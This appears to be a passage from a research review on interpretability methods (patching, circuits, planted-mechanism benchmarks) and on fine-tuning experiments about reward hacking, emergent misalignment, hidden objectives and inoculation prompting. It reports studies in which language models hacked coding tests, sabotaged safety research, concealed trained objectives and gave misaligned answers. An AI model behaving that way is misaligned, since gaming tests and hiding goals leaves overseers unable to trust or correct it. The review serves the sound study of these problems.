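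Every network handled lists with one large gap up to some gap size, then failed abruptly on larger gaps. Two-stage networks usually handled larger gaps than single-stage ones, but they failed too, so even the networks that sort long lists almost perfectly have not learned a fully general sorting algorithm.

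## Checking the mechanism inside the network

The two kinds of sorting network give different answers on crowded lists, so a researcher could tell them apart without looking inside either one. That doesn't work for candidate mechanisms that give the same answer on every input. For example, XOR of two inputs, A and B, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. An "either but not both" algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers 1 if only the first is true. A "one without the other" algorithm checks whether A is 1 without B and whether B is 1 without A, and answers 1 if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but they compute different intermediate values, which a researcher can look for inside the network.

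### Ablation, patching and interchange

Suppose a small network has three hidden units and answers 1 if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ is at least 2.

| A, B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ − h₂ + h₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here h₁ records whether at least one input is 1, and h₂ records whether both are. In a larger network, a unit's values are harder to interpret, and later units may not use them, so researchers change the values and observe the effect on the output.

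Ablation removes a unit, often by setting it to zero. Without h₂, the network gets only the input 11 wrong, as expected if h₂ detects when A and B are both 1. Without h₁, it outputs 0 for every input. Removing h₃ has the same effect, even though h₃ is constant across inputs and so carries no information about A or B. Ablation can therefore show that a network depends on a unit without showing what the unit represents.

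Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case of this in a small language model. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions changed almost nothing. Like h₃, these neurons had nearly the same values from one input to the next.

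Activation patching avoids this problem by using values from another run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: one on a clean input, one on a corrupted input that lacks the relevant signal, and one that repeats either input with a component's value taken from the other run. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. In the small network, running the input 10 with h₂ taken from 11 changes the answer from 1 to 0, while swapping h₃ never changes the answer.

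In large networks a patch often has only a partial effect. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the usual measure, with values below 0 or above 1 cut off:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network and in a candidate algorithm, then compares their answers. Both run on one input, called the base, and take the new value from another, called the source. With base 10 and source 11, the swap in the "either but not both" algorithm leaves "at least one input is 1" true and makes "both inputs are 1" true, so the algorithm answers 0. The network also answers 0 when its h₂ comes from 11. If h₂ is instead paired with the "B without A" step of the other algorithm, the swap leaves "A without B" true, so that algorithm answers 1 and the network doesn't match it.

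Méloux and colleagues define interchange accuracy for one such pairing as the share of matches over all combinations of base and source:

interchange accuracy = (1 / n²) × Σ [algorithm's answer after the swap = network's answer after the swap]

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of possible inputs. Four inputs give 16 combinations. "Either but not both" matches the network on all 16 if the researcher pairs its steps with h₁ and h₂. "One without the other" matches on ten, no matter which of its steps the researcher pairs with which unit. A wrong algorithm can score 62.5%, so a middling score is weak evidence for a candidate.

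### Many explanations of one XOR network

Méloux and colleagues applied these ideas to a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, which is small enough to search exhaustively. They deleted units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every unit a logic gate that fits its values, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, about 45,500 in all.

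This variety arises partly because a unit's values are continuous, so someone has to choose which values count as 0 and which count as 1. A unit might take three levels, depending on whether none, one or both of its inputs are 1. It is a "not both" gate if the cutoff falls between the levels for one and both, and a "neither" gate if the cutoff falls between the levels for none and one. Méloux and colleagues list the readings of a second XOR network in detail, and one of its units can be read as either gate.

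The researchers also searched in the other direction, from an algorithm to places in the network where it has perfect interchange accuracy. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 such alignments in the first network, including some for each algorithm, so perfect interchange accuracy did not identify the algorithm or its location. When layer size increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700.

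These counts partly depend on how finely one describes an algorithm. In the second network, Méloux and colleagues found 12 alignments, covering four of the 56 formulas they tried. All four formulas use the same two facts, whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and differ only in how they negate, combine or repeat them. None has an "A without B" step. Under that coarser description, the four count as one algorithm, though it could still be in more than one location. The circuit search on the same network gave 114,230 readings. The two searches considered different sets of explanations, but the gap suggests that requiring an explanation to hold up under interventions rules out many candidates.

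A more balanced training distribution didn't consistently reduce the number of explanations in an experiment by Méloux and colleagues. They trained 100 networks on different mixtures of the four inputs, with entropies from 0.8 bits to the maximum of 2 bits, where all four are equally common. The number of aligned algorithms didn't change significantly with entropy (p = 0.86). As the mixture became more balanced, the number of perfect circuits fell, but the number of interpretations per circuit rose. This is weak evidence about training data in general, because every mixture included all four inputs and so never left the rule ambiguous.

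Training on several tasks at once had a clearer effect. When networks computed several logic gates from the same hidden units, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change beyond that. Méloux and colleagues had expected this drop because a network with more tasks should have to use its units more efficiently. A researcher who wants an interpretable network could therefore add tasks that share an intermediate step, though nobody has shown that this works in larger networks.

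### What a patching result assumes

Reproducing a network's behaviour is a test that more than one circuit may pass, as the XOR network shows. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarise this problem as "validation is not identification" and list three assumptions behind causal claims based on activation patching.

The first is that the circuit is complete, so that no other route in the network also produces the behaviour. Much of the research on this studies how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary". Researchers traced this to a circuit in which "Name Mover" attention heads copy a name to the output and "S-Inhibition" heads steer them away from the repeated name. They also found backup heads that take over when the main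 ones are removed, so removing a head can make it look less important than it is.

A patch must also not activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that does nothing in ordinary use. In the small XOR network, running 00 with h₂ taken from 11 creates a state that no real input produces, in which h₂ indicates that both inputs are 1 although neither is. A fourth unit that responded only to this state would play no part in how the network normally computes XOR, but it could change the result of the patch.

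Finally, the metric has to measure the property of interest. A common choice for the Mary sentence is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". A patch can raise this difference by lowering the score for "John" without raising the score for "Mary".

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. They report the same result for 30 papers coded by two people, but those coders worked from abstracts and publication details, where nobody would expect such a section. Their argument doesn't depend on these counts, because Méloux and colleagues' network shows that a perfect score can fail to determine which algorithm the network uses.

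*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows how to find some of these gaps before looking at any output. Suppose head A feeds head B. Patching A makes B recompute its output from the new value, while patching B leaves A at its clean value. Like testing the two-cue network only on the input 10, patching one head at a time is therefore a mistake, because it reaches only some of the joint states of A and B, and two accounts that differ only in the other states are observationally equivalent.

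Patching one site at a time misses more as the number of sites grows. Kadu and colleagues proved that, for accounts that are cubic polynomials and heads connected by straight-line functions, it misses 30% of the independent ways two accounts can differ when there are two sites, and 71% when there are five. In recorded runs of three language models, single patches always revealed such differences to some degree. But in 171 of 185 runs, an interaction predicted from the connection between two sites produced a mean-square signal more than ten times as large when both sites were patched together as when each was patched alone.

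To test directly whether B's effect stays the same after A changes, they add the missing runs and compute

contrast = both changed − only A changed, with B held at its clean value − only B changed + neither changed

Suppose the score is 2.0 with neither A nor B changed, 2.5 with only B changed, and 1.0 with only A changed. If changing B still adds 0.5 when A is also changed, the score with both changed is 1.5 and the contrast is zero. If that score is 1.1 instead, changing B adds only 0.1 and the contrast is −0.4.

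In the GPT-2 circuit, with A an S-Inhibition head and B a Name Mover, the contrast in the median run was 2.6% of the Name Mover's typical effect, though the largest single contrast in a typical run was 17%. The contrasts were also small in all eight sentence templates of a preregistered replication. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise. Kadu and colleagues therefore call the result exploratory. The result is good evidence that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively in these prompts. The experiment doesn't test how S-Inhibition heads change a Name Mover's output, because the researchers set that output themselves.

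### Whether different circuits do the same job

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about what it means when a search finds different circuits for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, continue sequences such as A B C D … A B C, where the answer is D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture. They then extracted 75 circuits with an automated method that deletes connections that have little effect on the output.

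In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared an average of 37% of their combined connections, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band, so most of the difference between circuits came from rerunning the search. Connections that appeared for only one band also helped on the other bands, raising accuracy there by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. When the researchers swapped internal values between inputs from different bands, the four larger models gave the answer for the input the values came from at least 94% of the time, about as often as for swaps within a band.

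A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a task with two rules, where one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from a memorised list". In six networks where ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, the same tests detected the difference.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analysis while using the same model, GPT-2 small, and the same task, the Mary sentences. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published choices, such as the search method, the type of ablation and the metric, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that matter most. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement attributed the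 behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed.

Mahale argues that these circuits do not do the same job, because they succeed on different examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. This evidence is weaker than it seems. A third of the circuits had just ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and at some sizes the circuits were right only about half the time, so they were poor copies of the network. For accurate circuits, kappa depends on a few errors. If two circuits each fail on a different five examples out of 100, they agree on the other 90, but their kappa is slightly below zero.

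Bayat Makou and colleagues have better evidence on this point, because they swapped internal values as well as comparing answers, and their circuits for the four larger models all kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. But their result is narrower, since it comes mainly from one search method on a simple copying task. Even on that task, the largest model's circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer words, while its circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger. Mahale's network had the same weights throughout, so its mechanism can't have changed between analyses. Mahale's study does establish that a single extracted circuit can depend heavily on the researcher's settings.

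The way researchers test a circuit also affects its measured accuracy. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes circuits more stable by repeating the search on random subsets of the examples and keeping only the components it selects consistently. The paper proves that editing a few examples won't change the result. For instance, if each run drops 90% of the examples and a component has to appear in more than 95% of runs, the formula guarantees stability under any five additions, removals or replacements. On images unlike those used in the search, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate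 than ordinary ones. But the guarantee covers only a few edits, so if every crocodile photograph includes water, a component that detects water could be perfectly stable.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

Researchers can check a search method more directly by running it on a network whose mechanism they already know. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 such transformers for *InterpBench*. For most of them, a compiler called Tracr first turned a short program into a network's weights. Most weights in a compiled network are zero, which is unrealistic, so Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to carry out the same steps in chosen components.

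Gupta and colleagues used interchange interventions as a training signal. Whenever they swapped a value in the program, they made the same swap in the network and penalised any difference between the two answers. But suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network should do this in one node and has two spare nodes. If training never intervenes on the spare nodes, they can end up computing part of the answer. The researchers therefore also swapped values in the spare nodes and penalised any effect on the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the required answer every time.

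These networks can reveal previously unclear differences between search methods. Gupta and colleagues found that the deletion method used in the copying study clearly outperformed one that learns which components to keep, while a fast gradient-based approximation did poorly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on the same collection to test whether language models can explain what a component does, using 84 circuits with 163 labelled components.

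A second algorithm may also fit a network with a planted mechanism, so a benchmark could mark a method wrong for finding an equally valid explanation. The spare nodes are inactive only on the kinds of input used in training, so testing the network on out-of-distribution inputs may activate them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Success on planted mechanisms is a reason to trust a method more, but real networks may be harder to analyze.

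### Prediction and control without uniqueness

Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and compare it with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also recount a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that one patching method can work through dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2024) answered, among other things, that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the network.

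Yavuz's second experiment supports the point about control, because Yavuz steered language models without needing to know which subset of neurons was "the" mechanism. The models answered questions that required two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their values from a run on the first step alone. In 26 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then began its answer with the intermediate step, for example "France" instead of "Paris". In 17 of the 28 cases where the patch reversed the model's preference, patching either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to reverse it.

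The reply holds only where the rival explanations agree. If two accounts agree on familiar inputs but differ on unfamiliar ones, anyone predicting the network's behaviour after deployment has to choose between them. Yavuz's groups of neurons worked on rephrased questions but had much weaker effects on other questions. Removing a behaviour also requires more knowledge than inducing one, because the behaviour can continue through a backup route the researcher missed.

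### Planning behavioural and internal tests together

Before training, a researcher can write each candidate mechanism as a series of steps with named intermediate values. If two candidates give different outputs for some input, testing the network's behaviour on that input is enough to tell them apart. Otherwise, the researcher needs swaps for which the candidates predict different answers. In the XOR example, the two algorithms predict different answers for six of the 16 combinations of base and source, and including the other ten makes the average less sensitive to the difference. Asiaee stresses that any such average describes a particular distribution of inputs and interventions, and that researchers should state that distribution. By a standard bound that Asiaee gives, estimating the average to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes at most 738 independent tests, if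 the researcher fixes the number in advance.

Patching needs designed inputs as much as behavioural tests do. Suppose a researcher working with the classifier of coloured shapes patches a unit's activation from a blue triangle into a run on a red circle. If the answer changes, the unit could have carried colour or shape. Patching from a red triangle instead removes the ambiguity, because only shape differs. Researchers can therefore use the same separating inputs to find which rule the network follows and where it represents each cue.

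Each kind of test can also reveal mistakes in the other. Suppose patching a unit from the red triangle makes the network treat a red circle as a triangle, but the unpatched network classifies red triangles by colour. The unit may carry shape information that the network normally overrides, or the patch may have activated a dormant pathway. Conversely, shrinking a circle can test whether a network measures coloured area instead of shape, but the change may be too small to alter the network's answer. A researcher who has found the unit responsible can then check whether its value changes with area.

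Computing time usually determines how many networks get each test. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of processor time to extract 75 circuits. Running a trained network on a few hundred separating inputs takes very little. It therefore makes sense to run the behavioural test on every seed, then look inside several networks from each group it reveals, preferably with more than one method (see "Lessons from psychometrics on whether a test measures the mechanism").

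## Designed fine-tuning of pretrained language models

Gray controlled all of the small network's training data, and so could withhold one entry of a rule and prove that generalizing by similarity alone would give the wrong answer for it. A researcher who starts from a pretrained language model controls only fine-tuning, the last stage of training. Developers rarely publish the earlier training text, so the researcher usually can't check whether it included a "withheld" example. The model may already have learned the facts the experiment is meant to teach. Earlier training also leaves the model with tendencies, such as refusing to help with crimes, that can mask or exaggerate the effect of the new data.

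Researchers can still make some rival explanations very unlikely. They can invent facts that no earlier text contains, describe a behaviour without rewarding it, or keep the model's trained responses the same and change only the accompanying instructions.

### One aim or many habits

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Suppose the reward model has several biases and the language model learns to exploit them. The language model might have learned a separate habit for each bias, or a general aim of producing whatever reward models score highly. Either would lead to the same behaviour on every bias that training rewarded.

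In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model that can separate these accounts. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave the model false beliefs about 52 biases of reward models, then trained it to hide them. One supposed bias is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. They rewarded the model for exploiting some biases and held out others, which they only described. One held-out bias is a supposed preference for Spanish answers that mention a colour.

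| Explanation | Rewarded biases | Biases only described |
|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | Exploits them | Ignores them |
| General aim of pleasing reward models | Exploits them | Exploits them |
| Copying whatever the descriptions mention | Exploits them | Exploits them, even before any rewards |

If the model starts adding colours to its Spanish answers, a list of separately rewarded habits can't explain the change. Copying from the descriptions still can, so the experiment needs a control model that learned the descriptions but received no rewards. It also needs the original model's rate of colour words in Spanish answers, since many of those answers mention a colour anyway.

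*Diff Mining* shows why the control matters. It compares a fine-tuned model's next-word scores with the original model's and looks for the words whose scores rose most. On ordinary Spanish text, these included words for colours. This shows that training left a trace of the held-out bias, but it is weak evidence of a general aim, because a model that had only read about Spanish and colours together might show the same change.

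Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used a similar design and added the missing controls. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents describing "reward hackers" as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by ending a program before any test can run. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on the documents, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, to teach it to hack coding tests. The second stage did not reward ethical opinions.

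The resulting model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. The documents alone had little effect, so copying can't explain the result. Neither can an existing link between hacking and consequentialism, because the hacking alone also had little effect. But the experiment doesn't show that the model pursues a goal, since it may have learned what sort of character hacks tests and then behaved like that character. The same explanation is possible in the experiment with 52 biases, where a model might act as "an AI that exploits reward models" without pursuing a high score. Telling the model that this particular grader dislikes colour words would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model pursuing a high score should then leave them out.

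### Composing two invented facts

Language models can often answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" without writing down that the performer is John Lennon. They might look up both facts in turn, or the answer might have appeared in their training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out the second possibility by inventing the facts. For example, Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the model is asked where Russ's spouse was born.

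They made 693 such triplets. For 450 of them, the training data contained both facts and the combined question, answered with and without written steps, so that the model could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts. With 30 phrasings of each question and answer, this came to 68,580 training examples. They then tested the model on the combined questions for those 243 triplets.

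| Source of first fact | Source of second fact | Combined answers without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, separate document | At chance |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, same document | Above chance |
| Prompt | Prompt | Above chance |
| Fine-tuning | Pretraining | About 20% correct |

The failure in the top row isn't ignorance of the facts. All four models tested could recall them separately, and they did well on the combined question when they could write out the steps. (Whether written steps are a good measure of reasoning comes in "Lessons from psychometrics on whether a test measures the mechanism".)

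A network processes its input layer by layer, so it can combine the facts only if it looks up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If fine-tuning stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training only the early layers on the first facts and only the later layers on the second. Accuracy stayed near chance, so storing the facts in the wrong order is not the main problem.

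They then added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing Hay internally while reading "Russ's spouse". This failed too, but the models learned to represent the right person only on training questions, not on test questions, so the experiment did not show whether such a representation would have helped.

If a model succeeds when both facts appear in one document, that doesn't establish two-step reasoning either. When "Russ" and "Showing" appear together, the model can learn to predict one directly from the other. Putting the facts in separate documents was meant to rule out this explanation. Balesni and colleagues suggest the same explanation, although they also describe the result as successful composition.

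The bottom row is the best evidence that models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B an invented person's favourite programming language, such as Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No text could have linked the invented person to Scala's creator. The model could name the language's creator about 65% of the time, so combining the facts perfectly would have scored about 65%. It scored 20%, less than a third of that but well above chance.

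Some of the 17 sets of facts may still allow a shortcut. One example gives Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess the answer without having learned the fact. Testing the model before fine-tuning would show how much such guessing contributes to its accuracy. Guessing from names can't explain success on questions about favourite programming languages.

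### Why the facts fail to combine

The success with one natural fact shows that these models can do some two-step reasoning, so something about newly learned facts must make them hard to use. Balesni and colleagues speculate that training teaches the model to represent Hay in a form suited to outputting "Hay", but that looking up Hay's birthplace requires a different form.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this idea with activation patching. Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts about real people and countries, for example that someone is now a citizen of Japan, and asked them to name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 30% of 213 such questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% on the original facts.

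Shi then recorded a model's internal state as it read a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan" and inserted it where the question mentions the person's country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, one model's accuracy had been between 21% and 28%, depending on the fine-tuning method. The insertion raised it to about 55%, while inserting the state for an unrelated country or the old one gave at most 20%. This is strong evidence that the second step still works and that the problem is the representation it receives. A new training method that pushed the model towards the right representation raised accuracy on the 213 questions to 71%.

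This explains the weak performance with one natural fact better than it explains the complete failure with two invented ones. Japan appears many times in the pretraining data, so the model has a good representation to copy, while Hay appears only in the fine-tuning data.

The failure with two new facts also occurs outside fine-tuning. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built a synthetic corpus in which they controlled every fact. A standard transformer answered almost no combined questions if the intermediate entity had never appeared in a combined question during training. Networks that run the same layers twice and pass the intermediate entity to the second run as an input word did much better. Two of three variants answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. This fits Balesni and colleagues' speculation. When training covered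 every word, however, accuracy rose and later fell, even though the network still recalled both facts.

Large-scale pretraining helps only a little. A 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* tested models on questions about birth years. Every model scored at least 99% on single facts, but only the largest, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% on the simplest two-step question. Most of its advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came before the question. A researcher who tested only short questions or only smaller models would have reached a different conclusion about the same kind of learner.

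### The same behaviour under different instructions

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user can make it deceptive or hostile on questions unrelated to code. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this emergent misalignment. It may happen because producing insecure code is itself enough to change the model's character, or because the model learns from what the code implies about the assistant who would write it.

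Betley and colleagues separated these explanations with a control dataset in which the answers contained exactly the same insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests, so learning to produce insecure code can't be the whole explanation.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general method. During training, they add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove it at test time. In their simplest example, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, and a model trained on these answers learns both traits. If each training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers new questions in English, still often in capitals. If the instruction is about capitals instead, the model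 answers in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less reason to change how the model behaves in general. If so, the content of the instruction should matter, and Tan and colleagues tested this with insecure code. Telling the model that it was a "malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of the broad misalignment, as did telling it that its code often has subtle errors. A similarly worded placebo that mentioned writing code but not errors did not have this effect, and neither did a meaningless string.

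In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning on Anthropic's coding tasks. Models that learned to hack the tests went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the instructions said that hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned.

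Jose and Stastny replicated the rise in misalignment from reward hacking in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. Models trained on a version with the loopholes closed showed no comparable rise, which rules out reinforcement learning on code alone as the cause. When an instruction described hacking as aligned behaviour, the misalignment of models that hacked stayed close to that of models that never hacked.

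They then conveyed the same message by training the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then expressed approval of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. After it learned to hack, though, it was more misaligned than models that learned to hack without training on the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five comparison runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to split nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual split gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

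So the model's stated beliefs about hacking don't determine how it generalises. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association, like the one with consequentialism, more easily than they can override an old one, like the one between hacking and bad behaviour. This remains a hypothesis, because the two sets of documents also differed in size and subject.

### Removing a trait or tying it to a prompt

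A model that behaves well after inoculation may never have learned the unwanted trait, or it may have learned to show the trait only when the prompt resembles those in training. Either way, it would behave well on ordinary questions, so the usual tests can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary instruction, if it stays the same throughout training, can stop a trait from appearing when the instruction is absent. Varying the instruction's wording across examples reduced this effect. Tan and colleagues' placebo makes it unlikely that a fixed prompt explains all of their result, but the placebo doesn't show what happened to the trait.

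Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Misalignment*, tested this on the dataset in which users want insecure code for teaching, using test prompts that resembled the training data. Seven GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset looked aligned on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers with the same wording. The original control therefore shows that the request changes when misalignment appears, but not that it prevents misalignment altogether. GPT-4o models showed hardly any of this effect.

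A prompt can bring a trait back without asking for it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction at test time, most of the models almost never said they were Hitler. With the training instruction they nearly always did, and telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Results varied enormously between seeds. When told to be funny while roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

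*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in such models, the prompts that bring back more of the trait produce internal states closer to those produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than the similarity between the texts did. The finding is correlational evidence for the second account. Patching the internal state from one prompt into another would test whether the state causes the behaviour.

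These results come mostly from fine-tuning on fixed answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by having GPT-4.1 write its own wrong answers to trivia questions and then training it on them. The exact training instruction still brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Instructions that were only similar no longer had any effect.

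If a trait disappeared in every test, that still wouldn't show that the desired mechanism had replaced it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) examines models that agree with users' false claims about arithmetic. Inoculation rarely led them to reject the claim and give the right answer. Researchers should therefore score correcting a false claim separately from merely not agreeing with it.

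### What lies behind the hacking

Not every attempt to reproduce the link between hacking and misalignment has succeeded. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models and got consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment. They also tried six instructions, with one run each, and found no clear benefit from inoculation. On two of their tests, the most misaligned runs used inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against inoculation, because one run per instruction can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the random seed, and the model they used showed little misalignment to prevent.

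In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) found essentially no broad misalignment in two other open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, although both learned to hack. They told one model during training that hacking was a clear sign of a "broken, misaligned model". If hacking anyway taught the model that it was bad, misalignment should have increased, but it didn't. In *How Hard Is It to Inoculate Against Misalignment Generalization?*, Jose (2026) also failed to increase misalignment this way when fine-tuning on fixed answers, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had found an increase when using reinforcement learning.

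As a control, Yudelson and Ivanov also fine-tuned the same two models on misaligned examples, and both became broadly misaligned. The models were therefore capable of broad misalignment, but their reinforcement learning did not produce it.

The same hacking could come from a generally bad character, a general drive to get high scores, or a collection of specific tricks. A bad character should show up in conversations where there is nothing to gain, but it did not. A drive to get high scores should lead to hacking wherever a score can be manipulated. Yudelson and Ivanov found large increases in hacking on tasks similar to the training tasks and much smaller ones elsewhere, and concluded that the models had mainly learned specific tricks.

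The evidence against a general drive is weaker than the evidence against a bad character. In a maze task, the model rarely looked for the file that calculates its score, but the few times it found the file, it exploited it successfully. A model that wanted a high score but was poor at searching would behave the same way. Telling the model where the file is, without suggesting that it cheat, would distinguish poor searching from a lack of interest in the score.

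Asking the models about their goals is a poor substitute for such tests. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. One model trained on reward hacks sometimes said it wanted control and at other times denied having hidden goals. The study suggests that the original model's preference for harmless behaviour is still active and mixes with the new tendencies.

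### Treating pretraining as part of the experiment

The conflicting replications used different pretrained models, tasks and training methods, so we don't yet know which difference matters. For example, Yudelson and Ivanov's models discovered the hacks on their own, while Jose and Stastny gave theirs hints. A claim about how reward hacking affects language models in general needs evidence from several kinds of pretraining, just as a claim about a learner needs evidence from several seeds.

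*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) deliberately varies the pretraining across three models, each with 6.9 billion weights. Two had pretraining meant to improve their alignment, and the third was otherwise similar but had no such treatment. A strong inoculation instruction reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in all three, and instructions that asked for the trait worked better than placebos. This is good evidence that inoculation doesn't depend on this difference in pretraining, although all three models could share other features that matter.

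Researchers can also choose a model whose earlier training is public. Golechha and colleagues used the Olmo 3 models partly because their developer released the training data and intermediate versions. Researchers can therefore search the data for discussions of reward hacking and test the model before and after it was trained on them. This check will matter more over time, because newer models have probably been trained on text about these experiments. A model trained on text saying that reward hackers turn evil, or that they only hack rewards, might act accordingly. A researcher who knew only the fine-tuning data would then wrongly attribute the behavior to fine-tuning.

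## Lessons from econometrics on what an intervention on data shows

If a researcher changes a model's training data and its behaviour changes, the data caused the change, as long as nothing else differed between the runs. Researchers often also want to claim that the data changed the network's mechanism and that the new mechanism produced the new behaviour. Economists have a similar problem with programmes that people can decline. For example, they can offer job training to people at random but can't make anyone attend, so they have to work out the effect of attending from the effect of the offer.

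In a training experiment, seeds take the place of people. The researcher assigns each seed a training distribution, which may change the mechanism the network learns, and the outcome is performance on new inputs. The researcher usually can't assign the mechanism itself. Comparing networks that happened to learn different mechanisms from the same data can mislead, because the starting weights that led one network to the general algorithm may also have made it more accurate in other ways.

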